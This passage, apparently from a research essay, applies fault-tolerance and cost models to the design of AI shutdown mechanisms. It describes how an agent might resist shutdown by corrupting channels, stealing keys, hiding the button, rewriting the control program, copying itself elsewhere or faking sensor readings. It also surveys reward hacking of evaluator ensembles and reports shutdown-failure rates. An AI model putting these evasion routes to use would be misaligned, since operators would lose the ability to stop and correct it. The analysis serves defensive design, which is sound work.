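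Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, connects reward tampering to shutdown. In his model, the agent can switch itself off and receive zero reward forever, or rewire its reward channel so that every later reward is a constant more than twice the highest normal one. An agent that maximises total reward would rewire the channel and keep running rather than obey a stop order. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of the shutdown problem in every such environment. He proposes five separate scores in strict order of priority, with deferring to humans first, keeping the off switch working second and the task last.

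## When the adversary is the agent to be shut down

Suppose the company adds two channels to its original five and argues as follows:

1. The agent can corrupt at most three of the seven channels.
2. The operators are honest, and they send "stop" when the agent should stop.
3. The agent cannot alter the control program or the equipment that ends its processes.
4. Nobody can forge a signature that the design relies on, and messages arrive within a known time limit.

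The shutdown order gets through because the total number of channels, seven, is more than twice the number of corrupt ones, three. If several control programs have to agree, the same argument holds as long as the company runs more than three times as many processes as there are corrupt ones.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but engineers first adopted those premises for aircraft parts, which have no stake in the result. An agent that resists shutdown may be able to make any of the premises false.

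### The agent chooses how many channels to corrupt

The theorems assume a limit, *f*, fixed in advance, on how many processes the adversary can corrupt. *Payment Does Not Imply Consensus (For Distributed Payment Systems)* (2021) gives a typical definition. The adversary sees every process's starting value, knows the strategy that all the processes will follow, and then chooses up to *f* of them to corrupt.

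Engineers often justify *f* with failure rates. If each of seven channels fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least four are down together is about

35 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.00000034,

or one in 2.9 million. This figure says nothing about an agent that is trying to block an order. Corrupting three channels gains the agent nothing against a majority vote and might expose it. It therefore has reason to stop at zero if it cannot reach a fourth channel, and to go to four if it can.

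Suppose the agent attacks on 1.75% of occasions and takes over four channels at random each time. Each channel is then corrupt 1% of the time, as before, but the majority fails about 51,000 times as often. The designers could not estimate the 1.75% from past records, because an agent waiting for the right occasion has a clean record until it attacks.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. The agent's skill can also correlate failures across channels, since an agent that can break into the phone system can probably break into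 the database too.

The best reply is that *f* can be based on what the agent can reach instead of on failure rates. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Martin, Aiyer and colleagues (2005) defend their limit on Byzantine machines on the grounds that a trusted authority decides who may join and every machine belongs to an identifiable owner. They considered a fixed limit on faults "not tenable" for machines whose owners might all gain by cheating, so they added a class of "rational" machines, which follow the protocol only while it benefits them, and designed a protocol that tolerates any number of them.

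That model suits the cloud provider and the phone company, which have their own interests, but not channels that the agent has taken over. Martin and colleagues assume that rational machines do not collude, and they count any that do as Byzantine. Four channels under one agent's control collude perfectly, so the fixed limit applies to them again.

### The price of defeating a vote

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) explain in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that a motivated attacker calls for a cost model instead of a failure rate. A company can calculate how often more than *f* of its servers will break at once, but nobody can estimate how likely an attacker is to take over more than *f* without modeling what an attack costs.

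The premise about *f* then becomes a condition on prices: the cheapest set of channels that defeats the rule must cost the agent more than defeating it is worth. In symbols,

min *c*(*S*) > *V*,

where *S* ranges over all the sets of channels that would defeat the rule, *c*(*S*) is the cost of corrupting a set, and *V* is the value to the agent of blocking the order. The cost includes computing power, time and the risk of exposure.

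Suppose the seven channels take 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 units of work to corrupt. The agent needs any four, so it pays 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The table shows how changes to the design affect the price:

| Design | Channels the agent needs | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Seven channels, costing 1 to 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Two more channels, costing 8 and 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Two more channels, costing 1 each | 5 | 8 |
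| The original seven, but one stolen credential opens four of them for 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nine channels, costing 1 to 9, with the same credential | 5 | 4 to 8 |

Adding two strong channels raises the total effort the agent needs by only 5 units, because the agent ignores them and also corrupts the fifth-weakest channel. Adding two weak channels lowers the total, even though the vote can then withstand four corrupt channels rather than three. If the company hardens its strongest channel from 7 units to 70, the total stays the same, but hardening its weakest from 1 to 5 raises the total from 10 to 14.

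The credential does the most damage because it opens several channels at once, so the agent no longer bears a separate cost for each. The total cost in the last row depends on which four channels the credential opens, because the agent must still compromise the cheapest of the others.

The company can also change how many "stop" reports the control program needs before it halts the agent. With the original seven channels and no shared credential, the prices are:

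| "Stop" reports needed | Price of blocking an order | Price of forging one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 | 28 | 1 |

An agent that wants to keep running would try to block a stop order, while a competitor or a vandal might try to forge one. If the company fears the agent more, it should require fewer "stop" reports than a majority. A lower threshold also helps against the stolen credential. If one "stop" is enough, the agent has to corrupt all seven channels to block the order, so the credential lowers the cost of doing so to between 9 and 21 instead of 3.

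### Bribes and bonds

The designers may not think of the cheapest attack. For example, Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) shows that an adversary could split this ledger into conflicting versions with bribes of about $334, if the computers that vote on it, called validators, simply take the better offer. Many people take the cost of an attack to be the validators' total deposits, about $115 billion.

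An attacker can also bribe honest validators instead of corrupting them. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested an attack in which validators leave out a victim's data. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one corrupt validator, 58% with four, and 66% with one corrupt validator and three bribed honest ones. The last figure is higher than the second partly because the scoring counts the harm that the attack does to corrupt validators but not to bribed ones. Still, the attacker did not have to break into the bribed validators' machines. Similarly, an agent may find it easier to persuade the technician not to type the order than to break into a server.

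One defence is a bond, which is a deposit that a person loses for cheating. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment systems for AI agents, considers a committee chosen at random whose members have each posted a bond *b*. An attack needs *t* of them to approve something false, each loses *qb* on average when the attack succeeds, and the attacker gains at most *g*. The attack loses money if

*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

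For a gain of 100, four false approvals and *q* = 0.5, each bond must exceed 50. The price of corrupting a single evaluator who has posted no bond does not rise with the amount at stake. Bonds could work for the phone company or a contractor, but they are less useful against the agent itself, unless it owns something it will still value after the operators decide to shut it down.

### What blocking the order is worth

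Deterrence is generally weakest when the shutdown order goes out. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) compares attacks on Bitcoin with bank robbery. A bank robber faces guards, police who come to help them, and the risk of prison. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of the guards, which is computing power that must run at all times because the attacker can choose when to strike. Its users have paid about $36 million a day for this.

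In a shutdown system, the guards are whatever makes each channel hard to corrupt, and the police are the people who notice an attack and cut the power. The threat of shutdown can deter the agent from tampering early, since being caught might bring on the order it wants to avoid. Once the operators have decided to stop the agent, the threat no longer deters it, so the company gains more from detecting tampering before an order than during one.

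*V* may also be very large. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so harms them. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it can also strengthen this incentive. If an agent values its future so much that no loss would deter it, the company has to make the attack require more resources than the agent has available.

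The alternative is to lower *V*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, and so have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. *The Law of Stop* mentions computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's proposal for an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Such an agent might forge a "stop" order, so the company would have to guard against forged orders instead of blocked ones.

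Nobody knows how low *V* will be in practice. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that most agents will treat their goals as settled, so human intervention will set those goals back, whatever they are. It concedes that rewarding deference in training might instead produce agents that reliably accept correction.

### Adversaries with known preferences

A Byzantine adversary may do anything, even act against its own interests. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues asked what changes if the adversary has preferences among three outcomes: the honest processes all settle on one value, all settle on the other, or disagree.

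Suppose the agent prefers "continue" to disagreement, and disagreement to "stop", because disagreement leaves at least one copy of it running. Each process sends its value to all the others, then lets the agent run if it receives "continue" from everyone and halts it otherwise. If the honest processes hold "stop", their reports to one another are enough to halt the agent. If they hold "continue", the agent could cause a halt by lying, but it doesn't want to. The protocol therefore needs only one honest process, rather than a majority or two-thirds.

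Groce and colleagues showed that agreement is possible for any *f* < *n* if the designers know the adversary's full ranking of outcomes, even if disagreement is its favourite. If they know only that disagreement is its favourite, they need the usual *n* > 3*f*. If they know only that disagreement is its last choice, they need *n* > 2*f* when each process starts with its own value, but any *f* < *n* is possible when a single source sends the order.

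This supports making "stop" the default for an agent that wants to keep running. But such an agent may accept a few short stops if they help it run longer overall. Operators who suffer enough false stops will be tempted to disconnect the mechanism, so the agent might trigger some deliberately. A rule that halts it on any one report would make this easy.

Yamashita and Yasunaga study a "timid" adversary, one that wants to attack but prefers not to be detected. Their signed protocol for sending one value to many processes takes five rounds against such an adversary, however many processes are corrupt, but can take *f* + 5 rounds against one that does not mind detection. An agent might be timid for months, then stop once a shutdown order is on its way.

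In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013) model the choice of *f* directly. The designer publishes a protocol, then the attacker studies it and decides how many participants to corrupt, at a cost for each one. This order suits a shutdown system because the agent may be able to read the company's documentation. The participants in the model compute a result from private data. If corrupting them costs enough compared with what the attacker gains by exposing the data, there is a secure protocol with no fixed limit on the number of corrupt participants. If corruption costs too little, some tasks have no secure protocol, but designers can still look for the one that leaves the attacker least to gain.

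Most of these results need only bounds on the attacker's gains, not exact values. Even bounds are hard to establish for an AI agent whose goals came out of training, so it is safer to use its preferences to choose a default than to use them to justify having fewer channels.

### Orders that nobody sends

The second premise is that the operators send "stop". Suppose the agent prevents them from pressing the shutdown button. Every channel then honestly reports "not pressed", and the control program lets the agent run. No channel is corrupt, and validity holds because the program ends with the source's actual value. Adding more honest channels would not help, because they would all carry the same report.

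The agent could do this in many ways, such as hiding evidence that would have alarmed the operators or talking them out of their decision. A comment on the forum post *The shutdown problem three theorems* describes a hypothetical agent that hides the button, leaving everyone unhappy but unable to reach it. The comment argues that the agent should then shut down even though nobody has pressed the button, because the button's purpose is to connect bad outcomes with shutdown.

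Redundancy therefore cannot replace the requirement that an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. Thorstad notes that the original, broader idea of corrigibility also included a tendency to repair safety measures that break. He leaves this out of the shutdown problem, so an agent could meet his conditions and still ignore a button that broke by itself.

The best reply is to treat the operators' regular "continue" messages as renewals and halt the agent when the messages stop. An agent that locks the operators out of their office or hides the button from them then causes its own shutdown. The company can also let each of several people withhold renewal, so that the agent has to satisfy all of them.

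Renewals work only if someone makes a real decision each time. A busy team may write a script that sends "continue" every minute, and the agent then runs by default again. Even attentive operators will renew an agent that looks harmless, so the agent can still keep itself running by controlling what they see. Five operators who all rely on the same log file provide only one channel of information about the agent.

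### Redundant sensors

People on AI safety forums have proposed using many sensors to keep operators from being fooled. They often discuss a puzzle from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in which an AI system guards a diamond and could tamper with the cameras that watch it. A company checking whether its agent has halted faces the same problem.

One suggestion is to keep adding sensors until fooling them all is no easier than keeping the diamond safe. This restates the price condition, and it is a sensible aim. Independent measurements of power use, network traffic and heat would make it harder for an agent to pretend it had stopped.

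Another suggestion applies to a system that can hack all ten of its sensors. Its owners tell it to make nine sensors agree and one disagree, by the simplest means available. They expect it to hack the one that disagrees, and they then study how it did so, fix the weakness and repeat. This is a good way to find easy attacks, and each repair makes the next attack harder. But it depends on the system revealing its best methods, and a system that planned to use them later would have reason to demonstrate others.

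A third proposal puts a tag containing a secret key inside the diamond. A laser queries the tag continuously, so a thief would have to extract or copy the key between two frames of a high-speed camera. This could make tampering extremely hard, perhaps even for a very capable attacker. The weak points are attaching the tag and making sure the hardware destroys the key when someone interferes with it.

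The main difficulty is that adding sensors may not make them harder to fool. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that predicting the readings of all the sensors need not be much more complex than predicting the reading of one. A system that can simulate the room well enough to fake one camera's view can fake the view from any other angle with little extra work, just as the one stolen credential opened four channels.

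The same document discusses choosing at random which sensors to install and how. The owners would train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, then use it to predict the readings of many sensors that do not exist, hoping that some would reveal tampering. As with the random samples of servers, the attacker would not know in advance what to corrupt. But the predictions may be unreliable for sensors that nobody has built, since the model had no real readings from them to learn from.

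The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the possibility that two quite different causes, such as a safe diamond and a well-made fake, might produce the same sensor readings and that no practical amount of computation could tell them apart. It gives reasons to think such cases could exist in theory, and considers four ways to deal with sensor tampering even if they do.

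Shutdown is easier than the diamond case in one respect. Operators who are unsure whether the agent has halted can cut the power to the building, which does not require them to tell a real halt from a faked one.

### When the agent can alter the receiver

The third premise is that the agent cannot rewrite the control program. If it can, extra channels don't help, because the rewritten program can ignore "stop" even when all seven channels deliver it.

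Some of the earlier results survive in part:

| Earlier result | What is left if the agent can alter the receiver |
|---|---|
| A majority vote finds the right order if *n* > 2*f* | Most channels still deliver the right order, but the program may not act on it |
| Honest processes agree if *n* > 3*f* | The unaltered programs still agree, provided the altered ones are few enough to count within *f* |
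| The median withstands corruption of fewer than half the gauges | The readings still have a sound median, but the agent can replace the result without touching a gauge |
| A signature proves who sent an order | Anyone else who has the order can still check it |

Agreement among the correct replicas lets a database tolerate one wrong replica in four, but it may not be enough to shut down an agent. Suppose four data centres each run a copy of the agent and a control program, and the agent has altered one of the control programs. The other three agree and halt their copies, as the theorem guarantees. The fourth copy keeps running and may restart the rest, so the shutdown may achieve nothing.

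A simple physical device such as a relay can do better as the final aggregator because it has no software for the agent to rewrite, although the agent might still reach the program that operates it. If each control program operates one relay, and the power for all four data centres runs through the relays in series, any one program can cut the power. The agent then has to alter all four programs to keep running. If the company is more worried about false stops, it can use wiring that cuts the power only when two relays open.

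Lamport and colleagues noted that a vote may take place inside a system or outside it, among the users of its outputs. For shutdown, the vote should take place outside. *The Law of Stop* reaches a similar conclusion because attempts to guarantee obedience from within have failed. It recommends limiting what an agent can do before anyone needs to stop it, and adding outer layers of control that do not depend on its cooperation.

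Moving the mechanism outward helps only if it reaches every copy. Relays at four data centres cannot stop a fifth copy on servers the company does not own. The company must therefore prevent such copies, or be able to cut them off by other means, before relying on any of the thresholds.

### Whether the agent could obtain the keys

Far fewer honest channels or processes are needed if messages are signed and nobody can forge the signatures. A broken machine could forge one only by luck.

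A capable agent has several better methods. It may find the key on a server where it runs, trick a person or program that holds the key into signing something, or exploit a mistake in the software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

The same model then found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a signature scheme under review as a possible US standard. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version, it cut the expected effort to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can easily check this result by running the code, which recovers keys and signs chosen messages.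 No system in use relies on HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

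The statement shows that models can help find weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on, so designers should not assume that an agent has to wait for human cryptographers to find one. Because the statement names no algorithms, it does not show whether anyone could now forge a signed shutdown order.

A broken signature scheme also compromises every channel that uses it. If seven channels share a scheme, adding an eighth that uses it gives no extra protection against a break. The company can use different schemes on different channels, keep its keys on devices that the agent's network cannot reach, and adopt the post-quantum standards. It can also keep enough channels to meet the thresholds for unsigned messages, so that a majority vote still works if every signature fails.

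### Blocked, delayed and forged messages

How much a forged signature helps the agent depends on what the control program is waiting for. The table assumes that the program accepts any message with a valid signature:

| Rule | If the agent can block or delay every message | If the agent can forge signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Run until a signed "stop" arrives | It keeps running | It gains nothing, because it could only order its own shutdown |
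| Run only while signed renewals arrive | It halts | It keeps renewing itself |

With renewals, the agent halts even if nobody sends a stop order. Renewals also remove most of the danger from slow networks, because an agent that delays messages delays its own renewals and halts. But they make the signing key much more valuable to the agent. The company can require regular renewals and also obey any "stop". To avoid shutdown, the agent then has to both forge renewals and block every channel that could carry the order.

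Renewals also need a clock that the agent can't alter. If the control program gets the time from a server that the agent can tamper with, the agent can stop the clock so that no renewal ever expires. A cheap timer inside the control program's own hardware prevents this.

Delays also weaken penalties. Some blockchains try to deter attacks by confiscating the attacker's deposit. Budish and colleagues proved that this cannot work against someone who controls a third or more of the deposits if messages may take arbitrarily long. The attacker shows different histories to two groups that cannot yet communicate, then withdraws the deposit before they discover the conflict. When messages arrive within a known time limit, a protocol can punish such an attacker without harming honest participants, as long as the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the deposits. An agent that can copy itself elsewhere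 before anyone detects its tampering escapes in much the same way.

### Which results still hold for a stronger adversary

An impossibility proof gives the adversary a strategy that defeats every possible aggregation rule. With four channels, two of them corrupt, the strategy is to make the corrupt two carry the opposite order to the honest two. An agent that can corrupt two of the four channels can use this strategy, whatever other abilities it has. Impossibility results therefore apply to any adversary with at least the abilities the proof requires.

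A guarantee has to hold against every strategy the adversary has. An agent that can hide the shutdown button, rewrite the control program or take over more than *f* channels has strategies that the proof does not cover. The company therefore has to show that each of the proof's premises is true of its own system before it can rely on the guarantee.

The adversary in these theorems is stronger than a real agent in some ways. It often has unlimited computing power, knows the whole system and coordinates its corrupt channels perfectly. The impossibility results still largely apply to real agents, because making two channels carry the wrong message takes almost no computing power. However, a system that falls short of a threshold may withstand an agent that fails to find the attack.

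Designers can also avoid an impossibility result by changing the task or the equipment. The proof that *n* ≤ 2*f* channels are too few assumes that the control program must be right about both "stop" and "continue", so it does not apply if the company accepts false stops. Several processes need *n* > 3*f* only because a corrupt one can send different messages to different receivers. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) note in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that *n* > 2*f* is enough if every message goes out on a channel that delivers the same content to all the processes. The company then has to keep the agent from tampering with that channel.

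## Experiments with AI systems as optimisers and as voters

Experiments can partly answer whether real AI systems break the assumptions behind these guarantees. Researchers have trained models against panels of automatic judges, looked for ways to detect simultaneous tampering with several measurements, and asked groups of models to agree on a number while some of them tried to prevent it.

### Training against several reward models

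Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The reward model makes mistakes, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, much as a control program combines reports from several channels.

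Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this remedy in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five base models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each base model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each ensemble combined five reward models, built either from five different base models or from the same one.

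The scores first needed a common scale. The usual training method fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to both, which would make a median across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores close to zero.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But on two of the tasks, two models from different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. This was encouraging, because ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes.

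The ensembles did help. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the winner with a summary from the original language model:

| Scores used to choose the summary | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five that share a base model | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different base models | 90% |

The choice of aggregator mattered little, and the mean usually did at least as well as the median. A median protects against a few extreme readings, but the errors in these ensembles were moderate and shared by most members.

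Those errors became visible when Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. About 8% of the responses in the human preference data for a chat assistant were in list form, but after training, about half of the assistant's responses were. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models rewarded these changes, so averaging did not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training made the responses very different from anything in the reward models' training data, and that the reward models all made the same kind of error on them.

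### A rising score and falling accuracy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems whose answers they could check. An evaluator model read each solution and was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability that the evaluator assigned to "yes". The small model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching that of a model they trained on the true answers.

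They then kept training for much longer, and the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to insist that logic allowed no other answer, or to repeat its final answer many times, and the evaluator rewarded both.

Next they averaged the scores of four evaluators: the model under training and three fixed models from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. The trained model had found ways of writing that persuaded most of the evaluators, so a majority vote would probably have failed too.

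A small amount of reliable information worked much better than extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The answers appeared only in the evaluator's instructions, so the model under training could not directly know which problems they covered. A company could similarly check a shutdown system by sending a technician at random times to see whether an agent that appears to have halted really has. This works only if the agent can't tell when the technician is coming.

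### What a larger ensemble converges to

Adding more reward models removes only some of the error, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved. They consider a standard form of training, in which the language model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best possible result gives each response the probability

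(original probability) × *e*<sup>*r*/λ</sup> / *Z*,

where *r* is the response's reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Developers can draw *n* reward models at random from those their training process could produce, then train a language model on the average score. As *n* grows, the language model's true performance approaches the level it would reach if trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If that overall average equals the true reward, a large ensemble gives nearly the best possible result. But if the process tends to produce reward models that overrate long summaries, a large ensemble reliably produces a language model that writes long summaries. Going from five reward models to 500 makes the random part of the error about ten times smaller but doesn't reduce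 the error that the reward models share.

The formula also shows how training magnifies a shared error. If every reward model overrates a certain kind of response by 1 point, training makes that kind *e*<sup>1/λ</sup> times as likely as it should be, relative to other responses. Heavier training means a smaller λ, so it can turn a minor bias into a dominant one. The factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 7.4 when λ is 0.5, and 148 when λ is 0.2.

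### When averaging evaluators helps

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much a panel of judges gains from its size. If *J* judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Such a panel is only as good as *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges:

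| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In one test with real models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges.

Afrin and Shihab proved that a company cannot detect shared errors by watching how often its judges disagree. Suppose five judges all give a response 8 out of 10. The response may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 and every judge may have overrated it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores can tell them apart. The proof that four channels cannot withstand two corrupt ones works the same way. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those.

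Outside evidence is therefore necessary, but it can also be wrong. If the company compares its panel with one stronger judge, that judge's random mistakes look exactly like a mistake that the whole panel shares. Two outside checks can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's errors.

The amount of searching matters too. If a system generates *K* responses and submits the one with the highest mean score, and the judges' errors have no heavy tails, the shared scoring error inflates that score by at most about √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is roughly the variance of the error in the mean. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises this limit by only 41%. But the limit assumes that the judges stay equally reliable as the search goes on, which is false if the optimiser learns which phrases fool them.

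Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each from a very small model. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt, but the attempt with the highest mean score was correct on only 10% of the problems. Together, the five judges picked a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than the plain mean, though with so few correct attempts to find, the test could have missed moderate differences between the methods.

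### How far this resembles corrupting channels

During training, a model's evaluators work as their developers built them, and the model does not break into them. Each evaluator is right about most responses, so whether it counts as corrupt depends on which response it is judging.

Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 10% of incorrect answers, independently of one another. At least three of them will approve about one in 117 incorrect answers. The condition *n* > 2*f* fails for these answers, though it holds for most incorrect ones. A model that answers at random will seldom benefit, but training rewards these answers and makes them more common, even though the optimiser has no intention to deceive and nobody has tampered with a judge. Such answers are easier to find when the judges' errors are correlated.

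A stop order is a harder target for this kind of search. A phone line delivers a copy of the order without evaluating anything, so the agent's wording cannot change what arrives. The experiments are more informative about the steps before and after delivery. Automatic monitors may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour calls for a stop, and after the order is delivered, someone has to judge whether the agent has halted. The agent can influence the evidence for both judgements, and several monitors built from similar models may miss the same thing.

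The optimisers in these experiments also had a large advantage over most deployed agents, because they received a score for each of many thousands of attempts. An agent that never sees its monitors' scores has much less to learn from. Developers who train an agent on those scores give it a similar advantage.

### Detecting tampering with several measurements

In measurement tampering, the AI system changes what the instruments report instead of finding responses that they measure wrongly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing detection methods. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detector does not see in training.

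| Dataset | Question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave a diamond object in a list? | Checks of the contents' shine, hardness and printed description |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an editor adds if it does |
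| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Its results on test cases |

In one vault example, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks to report a diamond. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is safe. Because *n* and *f* both equal three, no voting rule can reveal that it is gone.

The detectors therefore need another source of information, and they use the internal activity of a language model. Roger and colleagues first trained this model to predict the measurements from the text. To do this well, the model may have to represent internally whether the diamond is there and whether something has interfered with the checks, and the detectors try to read this from its activity. The detectors also have a set of simple examples in which nobody could have tampered, so the measurements are known to be right.

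One technique uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. In 15% of the harder vault examples, the measurements contradict one another, which suggests that only some of them were tampered with. A simple classifier learns to tell these examples from untampered ones. If successful tampering looks similar inside the model, the classifier will flag it too.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a real success above a faked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the vault examples, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent on whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. Learning from failed tampering worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and clearly beat the baselines on text properties. No technique helped much with function correctness.

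For a company checking whether its agent has halted, the method that learns from failed attempts would be least useful against a careful agent, because such an agent might tamper only when it expected to fool every instrument at once. The benchmark also includes no AI system that learned to tamper by itself, because the researchers built the examples from hand-written templates and instructions to language models.

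Rentschler and Roberts succeeded with known answers, which suggests that a few reliable checks on the hard examples would help a great deal. The benchmark excludes such checks on the assumption that people do not understand the hard cases well enough to make them. That assumption is too pessimistic for shutdown, since a technician can walk into the server room and check, but it may be realistic for an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

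Biyani and colleagues tested shutdown directly in seven models, all able to check the sender's signature. The models failed to stop on 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in replayed developer sessions. These figures count any failure to stop and do not measure active interference with the shutdown procedure.

### A proposal for redundant AI modules

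AI systems can also serve as the voting processes. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose building a critical AI system from 3*f* + 1 separate modules so that it withstands *f* faulty ones. A system that tolerates one fault has four modules, which receive the same input, work in isolation, and each propose an action. The system carries out an action only if enough modules support it.

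To reach agreement, they recommend an established protocol called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, which works in three stages:

1. One module, the leader, sends a proposed action to all the others.
2. The modules tell one another which proposal they received. A module is ready to accept it once 2*f* + 1 modules report the same one.
3. The modules announce that they are ready, and each commits to the action once enough others have done so. If this fails, another module becomes leader.

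A corrupt leader cannot get two different actions accepted, because any two groups of 2*f* + 1 modules share an honest member, which would not support both.

The proposal is a design, and deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments with it. Their main example is a self-driving car with five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The vote prevents a false alarm if the four are right, but if the fifth is right, it overrules the only module that detected the danger. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this problem and suggest different thresholds for different actions. The designer of a shutdown system faces the same choice when deciding how many "stop" reports to require.

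deVadoss and Artzt also say that the proposal's greatest weakness is that its guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than *f* modules. The Space Shuttle ran the same software on four computers, so its designers added a fifth with independently written software. deVadoss and Artzt recommend similar variety among AI modules, with different designs, training data and suppliers. The experiments with reward models suggest that this may be hard to achieve. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues built from separate base models still shared their most damaging errors, as did the evaluators from different developers that Rentschler and Roberts used.

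Modules that differ by design will often start with different values, and the agreement theorem then guarantees only that the honest ones settle on the same value, which may be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt note that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. If the modules together make up the agent that operators want to stop, and all of them prefer to keep running, then every module counts as faulty (*f* = *n*).

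Relying on a leader causes delays when several leaders in a row are corrupt. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system without a leader. Several language models answer a question at the same time, and a second group scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Each answer's final score is the geometric median of its lists of scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median tolerates the corruption of just under half the evaluators. Jo and Park assume that honest evaluators follow the protocol and that honest answers stay close to what a known probability distribution would predict. If most of the honest evaluators overrate the same kind of answer, the geometric median will overrate it too.

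Voting schemes can also give more weight to confident votes. deVadoss and Artzt suggest letting modules report how sure they are, but a corrupt module can report complete certainty. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier voting scheme for this weakness and has the receiving agents calculate confidence themselves.

### Language models that fail to agree

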